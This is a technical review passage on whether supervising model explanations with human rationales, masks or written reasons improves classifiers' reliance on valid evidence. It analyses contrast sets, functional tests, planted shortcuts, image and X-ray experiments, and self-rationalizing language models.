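Attention supervision raised consistency with all six losses, by 4.6 to 7.9 points. Supervising input-times-gradient raised it with five of the losses, and supervising the learned extractor with only one. Consistency varied a lot among the unsupervised classifiers, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three seeds. The 7.4-point gain for attention with absolute error is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is only modest evidence with so few runs. The gains for the other losses add less evidence than they seem to, because all are measured against the same three unsupervised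 runs.

If the gains are real, supervision changed more than the displayed explanation. The share of pairs given the same prediction fell from about 26% to 18%, so the classifiers responded to the edited words more often.

Consistency adds little information here beyond the two accuracies. In nearly every row of the full results, the classifier got both texts wrong in only about half a percent of pairs, so consistency almost exactly equals the accuracy on original reviews plus the accuracy on edited reviews, minus 100%. For attention with absolute error, 3.1 points of the 7.4-point gain in consistency came from the original reviews and 4.3 from the edited ones. The classifiers improved on IMDb reviews in general, and only slightly more on edited ones.

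The contrast-set results also agree closely with the results on unfamiliar reviews. With the same attention loss, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 96.2% on Movies, from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp and from 90.7% to 92.2% on Amazon. Input-times-gradient with the order loss lowered accuracy on all three. Across the eighteen combinations and the unsupervised baseline, the correlation between consistency and accuracy on Movies is 0.93, or 0.78 without the two worst combinations. This close agreement suggests that both tests mostly measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar film reviews. Ferreira and colleagues also found improvements on such reviews, without a matching change in most unsupervised explainers.

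The test data also differ from the training data. The edited reviews preserve accidental cues in IMDb, but these classifiers learned from SST and could not have learned cues peculiar to IMDb. This may be why the unsupervised ones lost only 3.3 points on edited reviews, compared with 9.6 for Gardner and colleagues' classifier, although the two studies also used different networks. A contrast set built from SST sentences would better test whether supervision weakened a shortcut the classifier had learned.

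### Inference and functional tests

For natural language inference, Joshi and colleagues trained models on e-SNLI, which adds human explanations to the SNLI dataset. They tested on MNLI, which draws on other kinds of text, and on LIT, a contrast set generated by a program. Gardner and colleagues advise against automatic edits of this kind, because making an edit that changes the correct label usually requires a system that can already do the task.

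Input-times-gradient with the order loss raised F1 on MNLI from 46.2 to 55.3 and accuracy on the edited LIT examples from 43.7% to 52.8%, but consistency went from 16.8% to 16.2%. The additional correct answers must have fallen mostly in groups where the classifier still got another version wrong, so accuracy alone would suggest that supervision had worked well. The highest consistency in any combination was 19.3%, for attention with the Huber loss, a gain of only 1.2 times its standard error.

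I have left out the accuracies on the original LIT examples because they are doubtful. In six rows, they and their standard deviations match the F1 scores on MNLI to two decimal places, though the two columns are supposed to report different measures on different datasets. The match is probably a copying error.

Functional tests use short artificial examples, each aimed at one ability, such as coping with typing errors or negation. The score is the failure rate. Supervising input-times-gradient lowered the average failure rate significantly with every loss except Huber, but the individual tests moved in different directions:

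| Test, input-times-gradient | No supervision | Absolute error | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: negative statement made positive | 59.7 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Sentiment: positive made negative, with distracting text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 29.1 |
| Inference: hypothesis negated | 50.9 | 9.8 | 18.4 |
| Inference: opposite word in the hypothesis | 71.7 | 84.6 | 62.6 |
| Inference: premise negated | 99.9 | 91.7 | 99.9 |

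Some of these averages are very unstable. The 50.9% has a standard deviation of 32 points.

The order loss did best overall on the functional tests among the input-times-gradient classifiers, even though it had lowered consistency on IMDb and accuracy on unfamiliar reviews. The functional tests therefore support the general claim that supervision can help, but their results differ from those of the other tests on which loss to use. Part of the reason may be that Joshi and colleagues rescale each test by the range of scores before taking the mean, so a small difference on an easy test can count as much as a large one on a hard test.

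### Whether the marked words caused the gain

Joshi and colleagues report no random-rationale control for these tests, but three of their other experiments bear on the question.

First, they replaced the annotators' marks with a list of sentiment words compiled from two dictionaries. Consistency on IMDb was 83.5% with either attention or input-times-gradient and absolute error, slightly higher than with human marks. Supervising the explanations with common sentiment words therefore seems to be enough to produce the gain, without anyone reading the individual texts. The word list did worse on the functional tests, where only one supervised combination had a lower average failure rate than the unsupervised classifier.

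They also varied the share of training texts with rationales. With input-times-gradient and randomly chosen texts, consistency was 76.1% when 5% of the texts had rationales, 76.2% at 15%, 72.6% at 50% and 81.5% at 100%. If the content of the marks produced the gain, consistency should rise more steadily as more texts have rationales, but the spread between runs is large enough to hide a steady rise.

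The last experiment compared adding rationales with adding labelled sentences. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled sentences had a consistency of 71.8%. After 48 more hours of annotation, it reached 73.4% if the annotators had added only rationales, 77.1% if they had labelled new sentences, and 78.7% if they had done both. Ordinary labelled data can therefore raise consistency too, which makes a rise hard to attribute to rationales.

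In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used human-written explanations of SNLI examples, such as "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". They marked the words in the premise and hypothesis that also appeared in the explanation, then used these marks to supervise three attention heads in BERT's top layer with a squared-error loss. They trained on about 550,000 examples with 25 random seeds. As a control, they shuffled the attention targets within each sentence.

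| Test set | No supervision | Human explanations | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI, two test sets | 72.5 and 72.3 | 73.4 and 73.2 | 71.5 and 71.2 |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | |

Shuffled targets made the classifiers worse than no explanation supervision, so the content of the explanations mattered. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, random highlights often produced much of the benefit. If random highlights helped by adding noise that limits overfitting, they would help little with a training set of half a million examples.

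None of these is a contrast set in Gardner and colleagues' sense. SNLI-hard contains the unedited SNLI test examples that a classifier got wrong when it read only the hypothesis. MNLI is a separate dataset. ANLI contains difficult examples that people wrote with a model in the loop. HANS contains examples on which simple rules about sentence structure give the wrong answer. It comes closest to testing for specific shortcuts, but the gain on HANS is no longer significant after correcting for the number of test sets.

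Explanation supervision seems to have improved BERT uniformly, with no special effect on the shortcut of reading only the hypothesis. It removed about 3.8% of the errors on SNLI-hard and 3.9% on the full test set. Stacey and colleagues conclude that explanations help most with the hardest examples because the unrounded gain was larger on SNLI-hard (0.79 points, compared with 0.40 on the full set), but BERT also made twice as many errors on SNLI-hard before the supervision.

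The sentiment study used real contrast sets but no random control, and the inference study used a control but no contrast sets.

### CREST and training on generated edits

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, used edited texts for training as well as testing. Their classifier selects a few words from a text and predicts the label from those words alone. It learns which words to select without human annotations, so the method is related to rationale supervision but is not an example of it. One network creates each edit by masking the words that matter most for the label, and a language model fills the gaps with words that fit the opposite label. In one setup, the researchers only added these edits to the training data. In another, they also used an agreement loss, which encourages the classifier to select the masked words in each original and the inserted words in each edit.

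The table shows accuracy over five seeds; consistency was not reported. The revised datasets come from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, and contrast IMDb comes from Gardner and colleagues.

| Training data | Revised IMDb | Contrast IMDb | Revised SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 91.4 | 88.5 | 71.1 |
| With human edits | 92.9 | 90.4 | 72.4 |
| With generated edits | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.6 |
| With generated edits and agreement loss | 92.9 | 89.7 | 67.0 |

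Treviso and colleagues say that their generated edits improve results on contrast sets and unfamiliar data more than human edits do. The figures support this for some unfamiliar data, but on these three datasets human edits always did at least as well. One reason may be the lower quality of the generated edits. A separate classifier agreed with the intended label for only 76% of the generated film reviews, compared with 93% of the human-edited ones.

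The agreement loss made the classifier worse at responding to edits. Accuracy on revised SNLI fell by 4.1 points, about six times the standard error, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI did not change. The explanations became slightly more plausible, with the AUC for matching the selected words to human rationales rising from 0.774 to 0.781.

### What a correct response leaves open

A classifier that scores higher on a contrast set responds correctly to more of the edited words, but it may still rely on a shortcut, because the edits leave the shortcut in place.

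As in the reversed punctuation test, a classifier can pass a contrast set while still using a shortcut if the wording outweighs it. Suppose favourable wording adds 4 to the logit, unfavourable wording subtracts 4 and an exclamation mark adds 3. The classifier then labels both "A great film !" and "A dull film !" correctly. Removing the mark from "A dull film !" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.269 to 0.018, but a contrast set that never changes the mark cannot reveal its effect.

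To find out, the experimenter must also make the opposite kind of edit, changing the suspected cue and leaving the wording alone. The experiments with planted punctuation and identity swaps did this for known cues.

Some edits also introduce a new shortcut. Gardner and colleagues note that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" rarely appear in SNLI examples where the premise implies the hypothesis. If an editor creates a contradiction by changing the hypothesis "The dog is running" to "The dog is sleeping", a classifier that has learned this association can label the pair correctly without comparing the two sentences. Revising the premise instead avoids this problem because the same hypothesis then appears with different labels. A classifier trained on 500,000 original SNLI examples was 74.3% accurate on Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's revised hypotheses but only 54.3% accurate on their revised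 premises. This gap is consistent with the classifier relying heavily on the hypothesis, though revised premises may also be harder for other reasons.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can show that a classifier gets something wrong near a test example, but not that it gets everything right there, because nobody can write all the possible edits.

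In a later paper, *Explaining the efficacy of counterfactually augmented data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur, Hovy and Lipton add noise either to the words people marked as the rationale or to the other words. If the marked words are the valid evidence, noise in them should make a classifier less accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar texts. Noise in the other words should mainly disrupt shortcuts, which could even improve accuracy on unfamiliar texts. This can test whether people marked the right words. To test the effect of rationale supervision, the experimenter would also have to compare classifiers trained with and without it under the same noise.

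### Learning the editors' habits

Like the other scores based on predictions, a contrast-set score cannot rise if only the displayed explanation changes. Training on similar edits can raise it, but the improvement may be narrow. People who need to reverse a label with few changes tend to make the same kinds of edits, such as replacing an opinion word with its opposite, changing a number or inserting "not". A classifier that sees many such edits in training can learn that "not" signals a negative review. It will then label "not a great film" correctly but get "not a bad film" wrong.

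Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton measured how well training on one kind of edit transfers to another. The table gives accuracy on SNLI.

| Training examples | Originals | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
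| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on 3,300 revised premises gave higher accuracy on revised premises than training on 500,000 originals. But the classifier trained on revised premises did worse on revised hypotheses, and much worse on originals, than one trained on 1,670 originals. Someone who tested it only on revised premises would think it was by far the best of the single-source classifiers. Training on revised hypotheses transferred better, raising accuracy on revised premises by 7.7 points with almost no loss on originals.

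Training on a mix of originals and both kinds of edited examples gave higher accuracy on both kinds of edit than training on the same number of originals, but it lowered accuracy on originals by 4.3 points. This result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a third kind of edit.

The sentiment results of Treviso and colleagues are more encouraging. Training on Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's human edits raised accuracy by 1.9 points on Gardner and colleagues' edits, which different people had written, and by 1.5 points on edits from the same collection as the training data. The gains were smaller on four sets of unfamiliar, unedited reviews, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 points.

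Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce only simple changes, so they generate larger, looser edits with more varied language. Training on these edits improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

Rationale supervision without edited training texts is less vulnerable to this kind of gaming, but not immune. In sentiment data, annotators mark and editors change mostly the same words, so supervision that makes a classifier more sensitive to common opinion words will raise its score on most edits. This is a real change in what the classifier relies on, but a narrower one than following the meaning of a review. The success of the dictionary list on the IMDb pairs suggests that sensitivity to such words is enough to classify many of the reviews in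 those pairs correctly.

As with planted cues, the simplest safeguard is to keep the test edits, and others of the same kind, out of training and model selection. It also helps to have different people write the test edits and to record each edit's type. Gardner and colleagues recorded edit types for a dataset about the order of events. Their model got 66.5% right when the edit changed the order in which events appeared and 60.0% when it changed a word such as "before". Such records would let an experimenter report separate scores for edits inside and outside the rationale, or for devices that do and do not occur in the training data.

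Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton also trained models to tell revised texts from originals. If a model can do this easily, the edits leave traces that a classifier might use instead of the text's meaning. Edits that keep the correct label also test for this, because a classifier that has learned to reverse its answer whenever it recognises an edit will get them wrong.

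## Image classifiers in which the shortcut is known

An experimenter can separate an object in an image from its surroundings and show a classifier either part alone. Text is rarely this easy to separate. In the text studies above, Ferreira and colleagues compared several explainers but had no known shortcut, while Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut but looked only at attention and SHAP. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel planted shortcuts in images and measured accuracy once the shortcut stops working, reliance on the object, plausibility and faithfulness, all on the same classifiers. The rationale is a mask that marks the object's pixels, rather than highlighted words.

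### Clothing items with a planted cue

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted an item such as a shirt or a sandal onto an unrelated photograph, at a random size, angle and position. The classifier had to identify which of ten kinds of item it was. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a background subject matched to the kind of item (such as ships behind coats), or a colour cast over the whole image.

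The shortcut matches the item with probability p, which is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in the training images. There are ten kinds of item, so at p = 0.1 the shortcut matches only by chance and doesn't help identify the item. One test set keeps the training value of p and another uses 0.1, so a classifier that depends on the shortcut does well on the first and badly on the second.

Dembinsky and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch on 20,000 images, and fine-tuned ViT, an image transformer pretrained on a large photograph collection. When trained without the mask, ResNet18 learned the shortcuts as intended. As p rose, its accuracy increased on images with the same p and fell on images with random shortcuts, most steeply for squares and colour casts. The results below are for ResNet18. ViT started with higher accuracy and had less to gain, but they report the same overall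 pattern for robustness, reliance and plausibility.

### Constraining attributions or altering the inputs

The mask can enter training in four ways, which Dembinsky and colleagues took from VisFIS, the method of Ying and colleagues. Let a_i be the attribution of pixel i, computed from the gradient for the correct label y, and let E_i be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The added losses are

invariance = Σ a_i · (1 − E_i)

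alignment = 1 − cos(a, E)

sufficiency = CE(f(object on a plain background), y)

uncertainty = KL(f(image with the object covered), uniform)

Invariance and alignment are explanation losses. Invariance penalises attribution outside the object, and alignment rewards an attribution map shaped like the mask, since their cosine similarity is 1 when the two are proportional. The sufficiency and uncertainty losses don't use an explainer. Sufficiency trains the classifier to classify an item from a cut-out, and uncertainty trains it to give all ten labels equal probability when the item is hidden. Among losses for text models, the erasure losses of UNIREX are the most similar to these two.

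Each loss is added to the classification loss with a weight λ. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.05 to 1, with five random seeds for each.

### Accuracy, reliance and plausibility

On images with random shortcuts, altering the inputs raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, while constraining the attributions raised it by at most 1.6. Nearly all of the larger gain came from the sufficiency loss, since the uncertainty loss rarely helped. The gains were clearest for squares, and for backgrounds at p = 0.95. Without a planted shortcut, no loss made a notable difference. Accuracy often fell on test images that kept the training value of p, as expected if the classifier had partly stopped using a cue that was still useful there.

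For each loss, these figures use the λ that did best on the random-shortcut test images themselves, which favours every loss over the baseline. By chance, the best of five equally good settings will score about 1.2 standard deviations above their average. This bias could explain a good part of a 1.6-point gain, but less easily a 4.8-point gain.

To check whether the classifiers had moved towards the object, Dembinsky and colleagues defined foreground preference:

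Φ = accuracy on object-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

An object-only image shows the item on a plain background. A shortcut-only image shows the square, the background or the colour cast without the item. The cue always matches the label, so a classifier that has learned the shortcut perfectly can score 100% on shortcut-only images. A positive Φ means that the classifier scores higher on object-only images than on shortcut-only images.

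Φ should be read alongside the two accuracies it compares, because it can rise even when a classifier gets worse at recognising clothes. For example, if a classifier correctly identifies 60% of items from the object and 90% from the shortcut, Φ is −30 points. If training lowers these figures to 40% and 50%, Φ rises to −10. Uncertainty training had this kind of effect in some settings. The sufficiency loss raised accuracy from the object and lowered accuracy from the shortcut more reliably than any other single loss, again for squares and strongly matched backgrounds.

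Different losses did best on plausibility, which Dembinsky and colleagues measured mainly by importance mass, the share of total attribution that falls on the object. Invariance and alignment raised it by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. Training with the invariance loss optimises importance mass almost directly, since the loss is exactly one minus the importance mass when the attributions sum to one.

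The gains also depended on the explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues supervised the plain gradient, then measured importance mass with it and with five explainers not used in training. Importance mass rose similarly for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and for integrated gradients. It rose less, and less consistently, for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which blanks out one square of the image at a time. These last three explainers perturb the input and come closer to measuring reliance. Ferreira and colleagues found something similar in text, where attention supervision affected ALTI, which uses the same top-layer attention weights, more than DecompX.

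The losses that most improved the explanation improved behaviour less than the sufficiency loss, which does not involve an explanation. This reversal in rank is stronger evidence than the gap between a gain of 14 points in importance mass and one of 1.6 points in accuracy, because those gains are not directly comparable.

### A faithfulness score that fell as behaviour improved

For faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues used the decaying degradation score, or DDS. It erases an image in n steps, once from the most to the least important pixels and once in the opposite order, and records whether the predicted label survives each step:

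DDS = Σ (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

M_i is 1 if the classifier still predicts the label after step i when the most important pixels are removed first, and 0 otherwise. L_i is defined the same way, but with the least important pixels removed first. With a good ranking, the label changes early in the first order and late in the second. The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight.

In one case, DDS fell across the explainers even though every other measure improved. With squares at p = 0.95, training ResNet18 on all four losses together made it more accurate on random shortcuts, raised its object-only accuracy, lowered its shortcut-only accuracy, and moved its explanations towards the clothes. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the explanation more than the classifier's behaviour. The original explanation was faithful because it pointed at the square, which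 the classifier depended on. After training, the explanation points at the clothes, but the classifier still responds to the square to some extent.

A small example shows how this works and another way for the score to fall. An image has four regions: the square, the upper half of a coat, the lower half, and the background. The classifier labels the image "coat" as long as a score is above zero. Before training with the mask, that score is 4S − 1.5, where S is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it is erased. After training, it is 2S + U + V − 1.5, where U and V work the same way for the two halves of the coat. The full image scores 2.5 in both cases. The coat alone scored −1.5 before training and scores 0.5 after, which is enough for the label, so the behaviour has improved.

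| Classifier | Ranking in the explanation | Steps survived, most important first | Steps survived, least important first | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Square, coat, background | 0 | 3 | 1.55 |
| New | Square, coat, background | 1 | 3 | 0.55 |
| New | Coat, square, background | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows the case that Dembinsky and colleagues describe. The explanation ranks the coat first, although erasing the square still lowers the score by 2 and erasing either half of the coat lowers it by only 1.

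But the score also falls in the middle row, where the ranking is correct. The new classifier has two sources of evidence for the same label, so erasing one does not remove the label, and no ranking can score above 0.55. This could have happened in the experiment too, because Dembinsky and colleagues computed DDS on images with the training value of p, and at 0.95 the square and the item nearly always agree. There is a further hint in the results for the sufficiency loss, which does not push any explanation towards the object. With backgrounds at p = 0.95, it improved accuracy and foreground preference, but DDS fell for all six explainers. Its cut-outs also make partly blank images familiar to the classifier, which may also change DDS.

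A fall in DDS alone cannot show that training failed. Also scoring the new classifier with the old ranking would help separate the possible causes, as in the crossed comparison for hate-speech classifiers.

### Hidden objects in visual question answering

Ying and colleagues had earlier tested the four losses on models that answer questions about images, where random annotations can sometimes do as well as human ones. Their results partly disagree with those on clothes. The table shows results for CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks for the objects each question is about. The model receives a list of detected objects, so hiding one means replacing its entry with a constant. The shifted questions have a different mix of types from the training questions. Plausibility is the rank correlation with the annotations, multiplied by 100.

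| Added loss | Accuracy, shifted questions | Accuracy, relevant objects only | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 48.8 | 28.8 | 47.6 |
| Random objects hidden | 39.1 | 73.6 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 76.9 | 16.3 | 26.5 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 41.7 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 45.3 | 28.6 | 48.2 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 61.2 | 37.2 | 35.2 |
| All four | 43.8 | 76.7 | 22.7 | 29.5 |

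Alignment gained 4.8 points, the most of any single loss, so constraining attributions is not always weak. A difference between the tasks may explain this. A question about one object among many is hard partly because the model has to find that object, and the annotation supplies information that the answer alone does not. Each clothing picture contains only one garment, and the mask adds little beyond its location. An attribution over a short list of objects may also be easier to steer than one over thousands of pixels. Neither study tests these explanations.

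Across the studies, better behaviour didn't require more plausible explanations. Sufficiency raised accuracy on shifted questions by 4.1 points while plausibility fell from 28.8 to 16.3. Hiding random objects produced more than half of that gain.

The column for relevant objects also casts doubt on one half of foreground preference, accuracy on object-only images. Accuracy on relevant objects only is the same kind of measure, and training on incomplete inputs can raise it without teaching the model which objects matter. Hiding random objects raised it by 24.8 points, nearly as much as the 28.1 points from hiding the irrelevant ones. Another loss, which trains the model to give the same answer whether or not irrelevant objects are present, raised it to 72.5%, while accuracy on shifted questions fell to 35.9%.

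Uncertainty training had the opposite effect. Accuracy on scenes showing only the relevant objects fell to 10.8%, while accuracy on complete scenes rose slightly. The model had apparently learned to treat any scene with hidden objects as uninformative. The patched model in the "great !" example also responded differently to complete and incomplete inputs, but here the difference came from training.

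In the clothing experiment, sufficiency trains on the same images as the object-only test, which show an item on a plain background. Its gain in object-only accuracy is therefore weak evidence about complete images. Sufficiency also improved results on the random-shortcut test, which uses complete images. The conclusion that it reduced reliance on the shortcut therefore still holds, but it depends more on this test than on Φ.

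Ying and colleagues also tested random annotations for one loss at a time, keeping the real annotations for the other three. Accuracy on shifted questions dropped from 43.8% to 36.7% with random annotations for sufficiency and to 39.6% with random annotations for alignment. With random annotations for invariance, accuracy was 44.2%, so the content of the annotations made no visible difference for that loss. A loss can therefore contribute to a successful method without using the human information in its annotations.

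#### When plausible explanations go with correct answers

Across their models, Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation between average plausibility and accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19). They then grouped about four million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was according to the two erasure scores. In the most faithful group, the chance of a correct answer rose from roughly 12.5% with the least plausible explanations to about 90% with the most plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility made essentially no difference.

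If the highlighted object drives the answer, the model should be more likely to answer correctly when it highlights the right object. Otherwise, the highlight carries no information about the answer. Ying and colleagues say that the trends need not be causal.

The finding is about which predictions are correct, pooled over many models, while Dembinsky and colleagues ask what training changes, so both can be true. But it would be a mistake to train for plausibility and then infer better behaviour from a good erasure score. Developers can raise erasure scores without changing what the model does on complete inputs, and the sufficiency loss comes close to doing this by design.

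Ying and colleagues tested that kind of inference by asking whether measures of "right reasons" on familiar questions predict accuracy on shifted ones. Accuracy when the model saw only the relevant objects had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy on shifted questions, compared with 0.86 for ordinary accuracy on familiar questions. Adding three right-reason measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction (the correlation was 0.85).

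### Attribution priors on chest X-rays

An unmarked region can receive attribution even when the classifier could not have learned a shortcut from it. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using drawings of one or two crosses. In the training drawings, a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the number of crosses by its position. In the test drawings, the positions were reversed. An ordinary network relied on the box and got the test drawings systematically wrong. The researchers trained another network only on drawings in which they had scrambled every pixel outside the crosses. This network learned to count crosses and did well on the complete test drawings, but its attribution map still highlighted the box.

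They then trained networks on real X-rays for two tasks. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images with the condition came from the same one of two image collections. In the second, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive images showed the chest from the same direction. The test sets reversed these correlations. The masks marked a central circle for the heart task and expert-drawn boxes for the pneumonia task.

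The table gives the AUC of the predictions, where 0.5 is chance and a value below 0.5 means the network followed the reversed cue. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the pixels with the highest gradients, divided by the total area they cover together. GradMask and "right for the right reasons" penalise gradients outside the mask. Activation matching trains the network to represent the full and scrambled images similarly.

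| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Activation matching predicted pneumonia by far the best, with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. GradMask produced the most overlap, but its predictions were no better than chance. Viviano and colleagues conclude that a saliency map is a poor way to diagnose whether a network has overfitted to such cues.

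The paper describes GradMask as no better than guessing, which is right but incomplete. The network had not learned to recognise pneumonia under these conditions, but the rise from 0.20 to 0.49 means that it had largely stopped following the direction of the X-ray, so the attribution penalty did change its behaviour. On the heart task the gains are all small, at most about twice their standard error over ten seeds.

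Removing the surroundings also lowers performance when they are harmless. When view and disease were unrelated in the training data, an ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.76 for pneumonia, while one trained on images with scrambled surroundings reached 0.50.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a detector a convolutional network learns from patterns inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it. A mask marks where the evidence is without specifying what kind of pattern counts as evidence. It also doesn't prevent the network from relying on a misleading pattern inside the marked area, such as a difference in image processing between hospitals that affects the lungs as much as the shoulders.

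### Stronger constraints on attributions

Dembinsky and colleagues supervised the gradient only at each training image. Ghitu and colleagues extended the penalty to the region around each training point. Their method beat earlier ones on three real-world datasets by about 6 points of accuracy on average, and it worked with masks on only 20% of the training examples. The small effect of invariance and alignment on clothes may therefore reflect the particular constraint more than the approach as a whole.

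*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) trains the classifier to keep its output when irrelevant features change, which directly targets its reliance on them. This works well with few irrelevant features, but the training has to search for the most damaging change, and that search becomes hard when there are many such features. For example, if a classifier averages a thousand irrelevant pixels that each reveal the label, changing a handful barely affects the output, so an incomplete search finds almost no dependence to correct. The paper reports major gains from combining this training with an explanation penalty, especially on images of digits with many irrelevant pixels.

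### Cues that cannot be cut out of a text

The warnings about measurement should carry over to text, because they do not depend on the input being an image. The text classifiers of Ferreira and colleagues had already satisfied an attention loss while the explanations from most other explainers changed little. A faithfulness score can also fall because a classifier has gained a valid second reason for its label, such as a coat in an image or the word "superb" in a text.

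Sufficiency's success is less certain to carry over. In the clothing images, the mask is exact, the item remains recognisable on a plain background, and the square always lies outside the item. Sufficiency was weaker against the colour cast, which also tints the item, so showing the item alone leaves the cue in place.

Some shortcuts in text resemble the square. Keeping only the highlighted words of a film review would remove the exclamation marks that Herrewijnen and colleagues planted. Dialect, spelling and tone are more like the colour cast because they also run through the highlighted words. Identity words in abusive posts are even harder to handle, because annotators often highlight the targeted group's name as part of the reason for the label. Training on the highlights alone would then keep the shortcut and remove the context that could correct it.

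A word's meaning also depends more on the words around it than a sandal's identity depends on the background of its photograph. If an annotator marks only "failure" in "hardly a failure", sufficiency training teaches the classifier to treat "failure" on its own as positive. Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia networks suggest that discarding surroundings that carry valid evidence can do serious harm.

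The planted punctuation would allow a direct test. An experimenter could train one group of classifiers with an attention loss, a second on additional copies of each review that contain only the highlighted words, and a control group on additional copies that contain the same number of random words. The experimenter would then test all three groups on complete reviews with the punctuation reversed. Neither a better-looking explanation nor training on fragments would be enough to pass this test.

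## Language models trained to write their reasons

A language model can give its reasons in sentences instead of highlighting words. Developers who train it on human-written reasons may hope that its decisions will come to depend on those reasons, but the model may learn to write better explanations while deciding as before. Some recent work aims instead to train the model to report what its decisions already depend on, without changing the decisions. In that case, the experimenter wants the explanation to change and has to check that the model still relies on the same things.

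### Human explanations written after the label

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned six models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to output a label followed by a free-text explanation. The two tasks were natural language inference on SNLI, with human explanations from e-SNLI, and multiple-choice commonsense questions. Because the label comes first, the explanation cannot influence it at test time, so training on explanations can change the labels only through the parameters they share.

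The tests scored only the labels. They included the ordinary SNLI test set, SNLI-hard, pairs that people had edited to change the label, and examples with misleading words, such as "sleeping" in a pair that is not a contradiction. As a control, Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their examples.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained on labels alone. Each model was trained on 1,000 examples with five random seeds. The first figure in each cell is for real explanations and the second is for shuffled ones.

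| Model | SNLI test | Edited pairs | SNLI-hard | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +0.2 / −4.7 | +1.0 / −5.6 | −0.2 / −5.6 | +1.4 / −4.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | +1.1 / −2.0 | +0.8 / −2.5 | +0.6 / −3.7 | +3.6 / 0.0 |
| BART-large | +1.1 / −0.6 | +1.8 / −2.1 | +1.6 / −1.8 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| T5-large | +0.3 / −0.7 | +0.6 / −0.2 | −0.1 / −0.8 | −0.4 / −2.6 |

Real explanations did better than shuffled ones in every condition, so their content mattered. Shuffled explanations were usually worse than none, unlike the random highlights that often helped BERT. A model cannot predict an unrelated sentence from its input, and training it to do so may interfere with learning the label.

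Only BART-large improved on all four tests by more than twice the standard error, and its gains were not specific to the shortcuts. Real explanations removed about 7% of its errors on the ordinary test set and 6% to 8% on the others. The accuracy gap between examples where the telltale words help and examples where they mislead narrowed by 2.0 points, about one standard error. On HANS, which tests for sentence-structure shortcuts, all four models scored between 50% and 53% without explanations. That is close to guessing, so small changes there mean little.

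With more training data (up to 100,000 examples), explanations made most of the models, but not BART-large, worse on SNLI-hard and on the misleading words. Results on the commonsense questions varied with the kind of explanation. BART-large gained 2.2 points from explanations of why the correct answer is right but lost 4.1 from explanations of why the other answers are wrong. GPT-2 medium gained from both kinds.

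### Reward models trained on human reasons

A reward model scores another model's responses during training. Some reward models write a list of reasons before choosing the better of two responses, so the reasons can influence the choice. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on pairs of responses for which people had recorded which one they preferred and why.

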